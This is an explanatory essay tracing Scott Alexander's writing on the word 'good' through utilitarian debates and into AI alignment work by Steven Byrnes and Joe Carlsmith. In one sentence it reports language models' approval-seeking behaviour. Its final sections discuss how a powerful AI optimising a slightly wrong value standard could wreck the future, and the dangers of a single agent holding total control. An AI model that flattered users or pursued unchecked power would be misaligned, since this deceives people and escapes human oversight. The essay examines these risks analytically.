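Several of Alexander's readers agreed with him about the problem but resisted his solution. One could not endorse a system that seemed to require indifference to whether a sister or a serial killer was shot. Another reader answered that a utilitarian would not be indifferent, because the killer may kill again and probably has fewer friends who would grieve. Someone then asked about a killer who loves killing and chooses only depressed victims whom nobody will miss. The defender of utilitarianism conceded that the theory could favour the killer in some such case, but said that people form their intuitions in ordinary situations and shouldn't trust them in bizarre ones. The objector saw no reason to trust the theory over the intuition.

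One proposed compromise was to keep utilitarianism but give one's own family extra weight. Other readers pointed out that utilitarianism, as usually defined, gives everyone equal weight. The compromise also makes the method less useful, because two people who each give their own side extra weight can add up the same consequences and reach opposite answers, so the calculation can't settle their disagreement. This matters most for arguments like the one over Israel and Palestine, which Alexander hoped the method would help with. The example of the sister matters less to his proposal, since few people need a theory to decide whether to save her, and he wanted the method for stalled debates.

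Someone also replied to the commenter who thought every moral theory, including utilitarianism, rests on a "yay". The reply compared the demand for a "yay" to Lewis Carroll's tortoise, who accepts an argument's premises but keeps demanding another premise before drawing the conclusion. On this view, "yay" is the feeling of finding an argument convincing, and the argument doesn't need it as an extra step.

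The reply explains how a person can act on an argument without adding premises forever. It doesn't explain why that person should aim for total welfare. But the two sides of the drug debate may not need that explanation, because both usually want fewer ruined lives. If so, they share the cheer that the calculation needs, and they disagree about which law would ruin fewer lives.

Working out the consequences of everything would also take far too long. One reader preferred sticking to a moral system that is almost right over putting great effort into perfecting each decision, partly because other people can predict the actions of someone who follows a system. Alexander agreed that nobody can think like a utilitarian all the time.

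### Rules of thumb and units of happiness

Two posts published on LessWrong the same day took up questions Alexander had left open. The contributor Alicorn was taking a university course on unusual forms of consequentialism, the family of theories that judge actions by how good their consequences are. She had asked Alexander which kind of utilitarianism he meant, listing ten adjectives to choose from, and he admitted he didn't know the taxonomy well enough to say. He invited her to post anything enlightening from the course.

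She wrote about two-tier consequentialism, which her class had studied in the work of the philosophers Peter Railton and R. M. Hare. It starts from the idea that thinking like a consequentialist can itself have bad consequences. In an example from the class, a man buys his wife flowers and explains that, as her husband, he is well placed to increase her utility efficiently. His wife would presumably rather hear that he loves her. Railton's *Alienation, consequentialism, and the demands of morality* (1984) addresses the charge that morality can alienate people from their personal commitments in this way, and argues that consequentialism need not be self-defeating as a result.

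The two-tier answer is to train oneself to follow a practical moral code, chosen because following it has good results over a lifetime. One requirement is that the code still works if everybody adopts it and doesn't give people excuses to serve themselves. Consequences still determine which actions are right, and the code is only a means of acting rightly. Alicorn was not a consequentialist, though she had some sympathy for this version.

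Alexander's proposal also has two levels, with gut reactions for daily life and calculation for hard debates, but he accepts the gut reactions people already have. In the two-tier scheme, people choose their rules, and they would surely choose "slavery is bad" because it is easy to remember and seldom misleads anyone about actual slavery. The anarchist's argument goes wrong by applying the rule to a case nobody chose it for.

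It is hard to know when to set a rule aside. Yudkowsky commented that people are tempted to endorse almost any rule that appeals to them, so they should keep the underlying goal in view, as a painter looks at the sunset and not only at the brushes. But someone who reconsiders the goal whenever a rule is inconvenient loses the protection the rule was meant to give.

The other post, taw's *My main problem with utilitarianism* (2009), ended with a score of −1 but raised the harder problem of what to count. Modern economies, taw argued, satisfy far more of people's preferences than their ancestors could have hoped for, without making people much happier. Evolution would have favoured this, since an animal content with what it had would lose out to one that always wanted more. A commenter replied that taw was confusing utility with wealth and happiness. Fewer infants die and people live longer,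 which counts for something even if people are no happier.

taw also mentioned a problem with adding up preferences. Suppose Ann prefers plan A by 1 unit, while Bob and Carol each prefer plan B by 1 unit. Plan B wins by 2 to 1. If Ann's preferences are now written on a scale ten times as large, plan A wins by 10 to 2, although Ann wants exactly what she wanted before. To rule this out, someone has to decide how to compare one person's units with another's.

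Alexander answered that people can make such comparisons roughly, for instance by judging that a cake would give Mary twice as much happiness as it would give Fred. He also suggested counting how long a benefit lasts, so that a good marriage would outscore a new car that pleases its owner for a few weeks. He saw no value in giving someone a toaster they wanted if it would make them no happier. But he hesitated to say that only happiness counts, because that might imply people should wirehead, or stimulate their brains' pleasure centres directly.

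The "100 units of harm" in the drug example depends on the same choice. An addict who gets the drug gains something if we count satisfied preferences, but may lose if we count lasting happiness. Two utilitarians could therefore agree on every fact about a ban and still disagree about whether to pass it.

### Whether the remedy needs utilitarianism

People who reject utilitarianism can compare actions too. Someone who believes in duties can ask whether the state may imprison a person for using a drug that harms nobody else. This question is about an action, and "drugs are bad" answers neither it nor the utilitarian's question. The believer in duties may forbid one option instead of ranking them all, but still avoids the error that worried Alexander.

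By 2014 Alexander's advice no longer depended on utilitarianism. In *Ethnic Tension And Meaningless Arguments* he recommends asking precise, separate questions. People can ask whether the first chapter of Genesis is literally true, or whether Buddhist meditation helps with anxiety disorders, instead of debating religion. They can replace "Are you pro-Israel or pro-Palestine?" with questions about whether Israel was justified in building its wall, who should control the Temple Mount, and whether Palestinians have a right to return to land taken in 1948. Some of these questions are not about actions, and a person can answer them without a theory of welfare.

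Alexander ends the essay with an objection from a reader, who argues that groups and people matter more in the real world than abstract questions, and that anyone who retreats into narrow questions will lose to opponents who don't. Alexander partly agrees. He compares careful discussion to mutual disarmament, which works inside a community whose members all accept it and makes them better at solving problems together. His advice is therefore of limited use to someone whose opponents are trying to win over an audience.

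Alexander also divides policy questions into claims of fact and claims of value. In the minimum wage dispute, one question of fact is whether a rise would increase unemployment, and one question of value is whether protecting the poorest matters more than a strong economy. He writes that people who settle every claim of both kinds should be able to agree on the policy, but narrowing a question does not by itself settle disagreements about values.

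Suppose two people agree that a drug ban would prevent 1,000 years of addiction and cause 500 extra years of imprisonment. The ban is worth having only if a year in prison is less than twice as bad as a year of addiction. One person thinks the two are about equally bad and supports the ban, while the other thinks prison is three times as bad and opposes it. They now disagree about one number instead of about whether drugs are bad, and former prisoners and recovered addicts could help them estimate it.

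In 2009 Alexander wrote that utilitarian thinking, with enough effort, could get such problems "reduced, simplified, and resolved". Here it has reduced and simplified the dispute, but it will resolve it only if both people accept that preventing enough addiction could justify some imprisonment. Someone who believes that the state must never imprison people for harming only themselves will oppose the ban however much addiction it prevents.

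## Later use in describing human values to AI systems

The 2009 post does not discuss AI, and Alexander's ideas about "good" reached writers on AI through his later essays. Steven Byrnes works on AI alignment, which aims to get AI systems to pursue what people want. In *Valence & Normativity* (2023), he quotes Alexander's 2014 essay at length and refers readers to a 2011 post in which Alexander separates approving of something from wanting it. *An Even Deeper Atheism* (2024), by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, quotes a 2018 essay by Alexander. Neither work mentions "The Trouble With 'Good'", but the 2014 essay also describes concepts as earning good and bad "karma", so Byrnes encountered the karma comparison indirectly.

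### One number per thought

Byrnes uses "valence" for a signal that he thinks the brain attaches to every thought. Suppose someone thinks "I could open the window right now". If the valence is positive, the thought persists and the person may get up and open the window. If it is negative, the brain drops the thought and looks for another, partly at random. In the series' *Introduction* (2023), Byrnes compares this to how a bacterium either keeps swimming in the same direction or tumbles and sets off in a random new one.

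A thought with positive valence is motivating, which is different from being pleasant. Someone who is cold may not enjoy climbing the stairs to get a sweater, but the thought of getting it motivates them to climb.

Alexander's karma system assigns scores to things, whereas Byrnes's valence is a property of thoughts. In Byrnes's account, the brain of a person who likes the moon has learned to raise the valence of any thought with the moon in it. The person feels that coolness is a property of the moon itself, which Byrnes calls a perceptual illusion. Going to the gym also has no single valence, since a person may find the thought "I will go to the gym and keep my New Year's resolution" appealing but not "I will go to the loud, cold, smelly gym."

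Byrnes suggests that the valence of a thought is roughly an average of the valences of its parts, weighted by how much attention the person gives each one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that keeping the resolution has a value of +6 and the noise and cold have a value of −4. Someone who gives 70% of their attention to the resolution and 30% to the noise and cold gets 0.7 × 6 − 0.3 × 4, or +3, and goes. With the percentages reversed, the total is −1 and they stay at home. This fits the earlier complaint that a torn person and an indifferent one can get the same single score. In Byrnes's model, the brain keeps the separate values and combines them again for each thought.

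Simply adding up the appeal of each concept in a thought has trouble with thoughts about opposing something. A supporter of Israel dislikes Hamas, so adding "Hamas" to a thought should make it less appealing. Yet the same person may find "I will fight against Hamas" highly motivating. Alexander's "drugs are bad, so getting rid of them would be good" has the same structure.

Byrnes rewrote his answer to this problem in June 2026. He now distinguishes the brain's learned guess about a thought's valence from the valence it finally assigns, and holds that only the guess is additive. Innate drives can override the guess, which is how he explains the pleasure of imagining an enemy's defeat. He thinks people who look forward to avoiding traffic may simply be picturing clear roads. He admits he has not worked out all the details. The overrides make the additive rule harder to test, because someone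 could invoke one whenever the sum comes out wrong. Testing the rule would require a separate account of when each drive overrides the guess. Byrnes had earlier told a sceptical reader that little else in the series depends on additivity.

Byrnes's list of innate drives also adds detail to Alexander's guess about where scores first come from. The list includes avoiding pain, eating when hungry and being liked. If one thing regularly leads to another, its valence moves towards the other's, so people who often find a "like" when they open Twitter come to feel drawn to opening it. In a simplified version where each repetition closes a tenth of the gap, something neutral that leads ten times to something worth 10 ends up worth about 6.5.

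### What it means to like a concept

The valence of a plan or an imagined future amounts to a quick judgment of whether it is good or bad, and people tend to act on that judgment. Byrnes calls the valence of a concept such as "Israel", "capitalism" or "superhero movies" a learned rule of thumb. He argues that it is not the same kind of judgment, because with a concept there is nothing in particular to do or bring about. A person with a positive valence for "Israel" has in effect learned that the more a plan involves Israel, the more likely they are to want it carried out.

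Byrnes uses this to interpret a game that Alexander describes in the 2014 essay. One player tries to attach as much good karma as possible to "Israel", for example by calling it the freest country in the Middle East. The other tries to attach bad karma by bringing up the people in the Occupied Territories who have no say. Alexander calls such arguments meaningless because the players are not debating a fact, a moral principle or a policy. Byrnes thinks they are debating whether to adopt the rule of thumb. Each player brings up cases where the rule agrees with or contradicts the other's existing reactions. The winner has an advantage when the two later argue about a policy.

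People can disagree about such a rule and still agree on every decision. Byrnes has a friend who shares most of his views on specific economic policies but strongly dislikes "capitalism", which Byrnes likes. They also disagree about what counts as capitalism, and the two disagreements mostly cancel out.

A strong reaction to a broad concept tends to cause one of two problems. "Religion" covers everything from ancient Shinto rituals to a Pope-themed trinket that Byrnes bought in a Vatican gift shop, so someone who likes or dislikes all of it will misjudge some of the items. Or they may redraw the concept to fit their reaction, as when an admirer of religion says that Scientology isn't really one. In *Valence & Beliefs*, Byrnes explains this by proposing that the brain sorts things into categories partly by valence, as it does by appearance or smell. He notes that checklists for spotting cults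 never list being bad as a criterion, but he sees nothing wrong with using "cult" to mean a close-knit ideological group that the speaker dislikes. He thinks the confusion starts when the speaker insists that the word is purely descriptive.

In his complaint about the category "drugs", Alexander assumed that people form the category first and then give it a bad score. If Byrnes is right, the score also affects what people put in the category. That would explain how a cigarette company could call its workplace drug-free without anyone there feeling that they were lying.

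Byrnes wants people to keep these rules of thumb, because without them they would have no way to judge an unfamiliar plan. He keeps his own mild reactions to "communism" (boo) and "ice cream" (yay), but recommends asking follow-up questions, such as whether "communism" means Stalin's, Deng Xiaoping's or that of a small band of hunter-gatherers. He expects this habit to make broad concepts more neutral over time and to attach stronger reactions to specific features.

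This is close to Alexander's advice to compare actions, but Alexander contrasted utilitarian calculation with the mind's native yays and boos, while Byrnes holds that the calculation depends on them too. He imagines telling someone that it is important to wear trousers with an even number of belt loops, since otherwise the number would be odd. This doesn't persuade the listener, who doesn't care whether the number is odd. Likewise, an argument that a policy would prevent addiction persuades only people for whom addiction already has negative valence.

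### Whether AI systems would make the same errors

Byrnes thinks engineers could not leave the halo effect and wishful thinking out of an AI without making it much less capable. Some evolutionary psychologists explain both as quirks that helped our ancestors to reproduce, for instance because it is easier to persuade others of a self-serving belief if you hold it yourself. If that were the full explanation, engineers could leave the quirks out without that loss.

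Byrnes's argument starts from the view that the brain combines a model of the world, which learns by predicting sensory input, with a system that learns from reward which thoughts to pursue. Wanting something to be true does not directly change the model, so people don't keep opening an empty wallet expecting to find it full. But desires affect what a person looks at. Someone who wants to believe that socialists are violent can search for news about violent socialists and read the first 50 stories, and the model will learn from them. An AI that chose its own reading and directed its own thinking would have the same weakness. In 2023 Byrnes made an exception for systems such as GPT-4, which he thought could not direct their thinking this way. AI agents that decide for themselves what to look up are closer to the kind he had in mind.

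The halo effect has a different source in his theory. Valence is one of the signals the model receives, and it can be real evidence about other traits, as in his example of the purple shirts. A learning system with access to its own good-or-bad signal would find similar patterns and use them, sometimes too heavily.

Byrnes expects a capable AI to correct for much of this, as people can. He jokes that we should enrol it at CFAR, which teaches reasoning skills, and that a sufficiently smart AI would enrol itself. However, his own examples suggest that the correction would be uneven. People deceive themselves more about politics, where a false belief does them little harm, than about whether they packed an umbrella, where a mistake gets them wet. An AI would likewise have less reason to correct beliefs that never interfered with its goals.

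Byrnes bases this prediction on a theory of the brain and offers no experiments on AI systems to support it. Language models could also acquire human habits more directly. In *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, Byrnes attributes their approval-seeking behaviour to how strongly imitation of humans shapes them. A model trained on human writing could pick up halo effects from the text in the same way, even if it had nothing like valence.

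### Approving, wanting and liking

The makers of an AI meant to serve human values have to find out what those values are, and the obvious method is to ask people. Byrnes is willing to define a person's values as whatever the person says they are, jokes and lies aside, but he warns that values defined this way may have little influence on behaviour.

He explains the gap with a smoker who wants to quit. The thought of a cigarette has positive valence, so the smoker smokes. The thought of being someone who craves cigarettes has negative valence, so the smoker also wishes the craving would go away. When the smoker considers saying "I'm going to quit", the smoker is evaluating only the act of saying it. The most vivid consequences are how the smoker will look, to others and to themselves, while the weeks without cigarettes are distant and vague. The smoker can therefore say it sincerely and smoke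 a cigarette an hour later.

Such a value still affects how a person thinks and feels. Someone who values being a good friend but is a bad one will feel guilty, deny it, make excuses or avoid thinking about it. If they did none of these things, Byrnes would conclude that they had been lying or confused about the value.

Alexander had made a similar point on LessWrong in 2011, using three terms. Liking something means enjoying it, wanting it means being motivated to get it, and approving of it means endorsing the desire for it. Each can occur without the others. A heroin addict may like and want heroin without approving of it. Alexander wanted to play disc golf and approved of it as exercise, but felt only stress and anger while playing. He enjoyed non-fiction and approved of reading it, but could rarely bring himself to start. Someone who calls heroin, disc golf or non-fiction "good" could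 mean that they like it, want it or approve of it.

Alexander proposed that approval is a real but weak motive, strong enough to control easy actions, such as telling friends that one will learn Swahili, but too weak to make anyone study it. People therefore use easy actions to constrain hard ones. For example, a dieter leaves the sweets in the shop, and a compulsive shopper freezes her credit cards in ice. One reader warned that announcing a goal may make people less likely to pursue it.

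At the end of the post, Alexander applied this to a future in which almost omnipotent machines act on human preferences. People would presumably state those preferences in some effortless way, such as typing commands, so the machines would serve what people approve of and ignore much of what they want and like. He called this "an ultimate triumph" for the approving part of the mind. One reader was content with this, and declined to treat the wanting and liking parts as moral agents until they learned how to influence an AI's programming.

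Neither people's stated goals nor their behaviour gives an AI a full account of what they mean by a good life. People approve of working in soup kitchens more readily than they enjoy it, so an AI that relied only on their stated goals might give them dutiful lives that would not suit everyone. An AI that learned from their behaviour instead would learn their cravings.

Yudkowsky has proposed coherent extrapolated volition, in which an AI acts on what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought for longer. Byrnes doubts that there is a definite answer to what people would want, because the result may depend on the order in which ideas occur to them. Someone who comes to admire trusting their gut, for example, will do the rest of their reflecting differently.

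Byrnes also expects different people to reach different moral conclusions. Almost everyone has the same kinds of innate drives, but their strengths vary, and many moral questions require weighing compassion against the desire for revenge or approval. This bears on the 2008 reply from Yudkowsky's defenders that a shared psychology gives people nearly the same standards. One of Byrnes's readers accepted the criticism for humanity as a whole but thought the idea could still work for a single person. Even then, the problem of order would remain. Byrnes says he has low confidence in these conclusions.

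### Meanings that agree until someone maximises them

Alexander's 2018 essay, *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life*, starts from a statistical fact he credits to the LessWrong contributor Thrasymachus. People with strong arms usually have strong grips, but the person with the strongest arm seldom has the strongest grip. The word "strong" is therefore useful for comparing Mike Tyson with an 80-year-old woman, but much less useful for comparing him with another champion.

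Alexander thinks "happy" works the same way. Scandinavian countries come first when researchers ask people to rate their lives from 0 to 10. Latin American countries lead on positive emotion, and African countries on how meaningful people find their lives. A child learns the word from easy cases, such as a rich man with a loving family and a prisoner in chronic pain. These cases don't show how much each part of happiness should count, so two children can learn different concepts and never notice.

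Suppose, with invented numbers, that Ruth weights happiness as 70% life satisfaction and 30% positive emotion, and Gus does the reverse. The rich man scores 9 on both ingredients and the prisoner scores 1 on both, so Ruth and Gus agree on their overall scores. A Finn with 9 for satisfaction and 5 for emotion gets 7.8 from Ruth and 6.2 from Gus. A Costa Rican with 5 for satisfaction and 9 for emotion gets 6.2 from Ruth and 7.8 from Gus, so they disagree about which of the two is happier.

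One reader suggested setting the weights by principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the single scale capturing the most variation. Others replied that this shows how the ingredients vary together, not which of them matters more to happiness.

Alexander's main subject is morality. Utilitarians, religious people and people who believe in moral rules all favour giving to charity and oppose stealing from the poor. He jokes that their theories, taken to extremes, recommend filling the universe with rats on heroin, singing hymns forever inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone, and universal libertarianism. These outcomes differ far more than two strong men do, so he switches to the San Francisco Bay Area's rail map as an analogy. Several lines share a route from Balboa Park to West Oakland, then the Red Line goes to Richmond and the Green Line to Warm Springs. Passengers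 on the shared stretch need not know which line they are on. Alexander suspects that his own morality amounts to following every line at once, so he would find any of the final stops repugnant.

In 2009 Alexander offered utilitarianism as the way out of confusion about "good". By 2018 he saw it as one of several theories that fit familiar cases but go wrong far outside them. His earlier advice still works for questions like drug policy, where the options are ordinary laws and most theories count the same things as harms, but that does not justify choosing one theory and applying it without limit. Alexander adds that the difficulty arises only for people who, like him, think morality depends on our conception of it. Someone who believes in moral facts can simply try to do what is right.

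One reader concluded that people should stay in situations where several moral systems agree. Another thought this was a good rule for people today, since none of them has the power to remake the world, but a problematic one for thinking about beings that might. The essay touches on such power only in passing, when it mentions people arguing about how to arrange the world after the Singularity.

Carlsmith connects this idea to Yudkowsky's argument that human value is fragile: a powerful AI whose goals omitted just one important part of it could produce a worthless future. Without a dislike of boredom, for example, the AI might replay one perfect experience forever. In Carlsmith's reconstruction of the reasoning, two standards may agree across the options people normally consider, but a powerful optimiser searches a far larger space, where they can disagree. The option that scores highest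 by the slightly wrong standard may then be no better, by the right one, than an option picked at random. Carlsmith does not regard this as a proof, because it needs an explanation of when and why the standards disagree.

The happiness example shows how maximising can widen a small difference. Suppose an AI has 10 units to divide between satisfaction and emotion. An even split is worth 5 to Ruth and 5 to Gus. If the AI maximises Ruth's version, it puts all 10 units into satisfaction, which is worth 7 to her but only 3 to Gus, even though the two agree about nearly everyone they meet.

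Carlsmith mainly asks why this reasoning should apply only to AI. Some of his friends would be content to repeat a perfect experience endlessly, which Yudkowsky counts as a ruined future. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness as possible, and negative utilitarians want as little suffering as possible. The two groups think in similar ways and read the same blogs, but at the extreme the first wants a universe full of bliss and the second wants an empty one. Carlsmith says nobody has yet defended the convenient empirical assumption that people's values would converge if they reflected for long enough.

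Taken far enough, the reasoning would lead each person to distrust everyone else with great power, and even their own future self, who might have changed slightly after reading a book. Carlsmith does not accept that conclusion. He thinks a great many people would do far better with such power than an AI that only wanted paperclips, the stock example of a pointless goal.

One reason differences might matter less is that wants can be satisfied. Suppose each extra unit of satisfaction or emotion adds less than the one before, so that 4 units are worth only twice as much as 1. The AI serving Ruth would then put about 8.4 units into satisfaction and 1.6 into emotion. Gus would get 72% of the most he could have had, compared with 43% in the earlier case. Carlsmith mentions this possibility but asks whether human values work this way, and whether engineers could build an AI whose values did.

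Carlsmith also points out that people have never needed identical values to live together. They rely partly on checks and balances, which keep anyone from imposing one idea of the good on everybody else. On this view, much of the danger comes from imagining a single agent, human or machine, with total control. Dividing power among many AI systems would not be enough by itself, since they might all be indifferent to people. He concludes that those who care about good outcomes need enough power to protect those outcomes, which is much less than the power to dictate the whole future.
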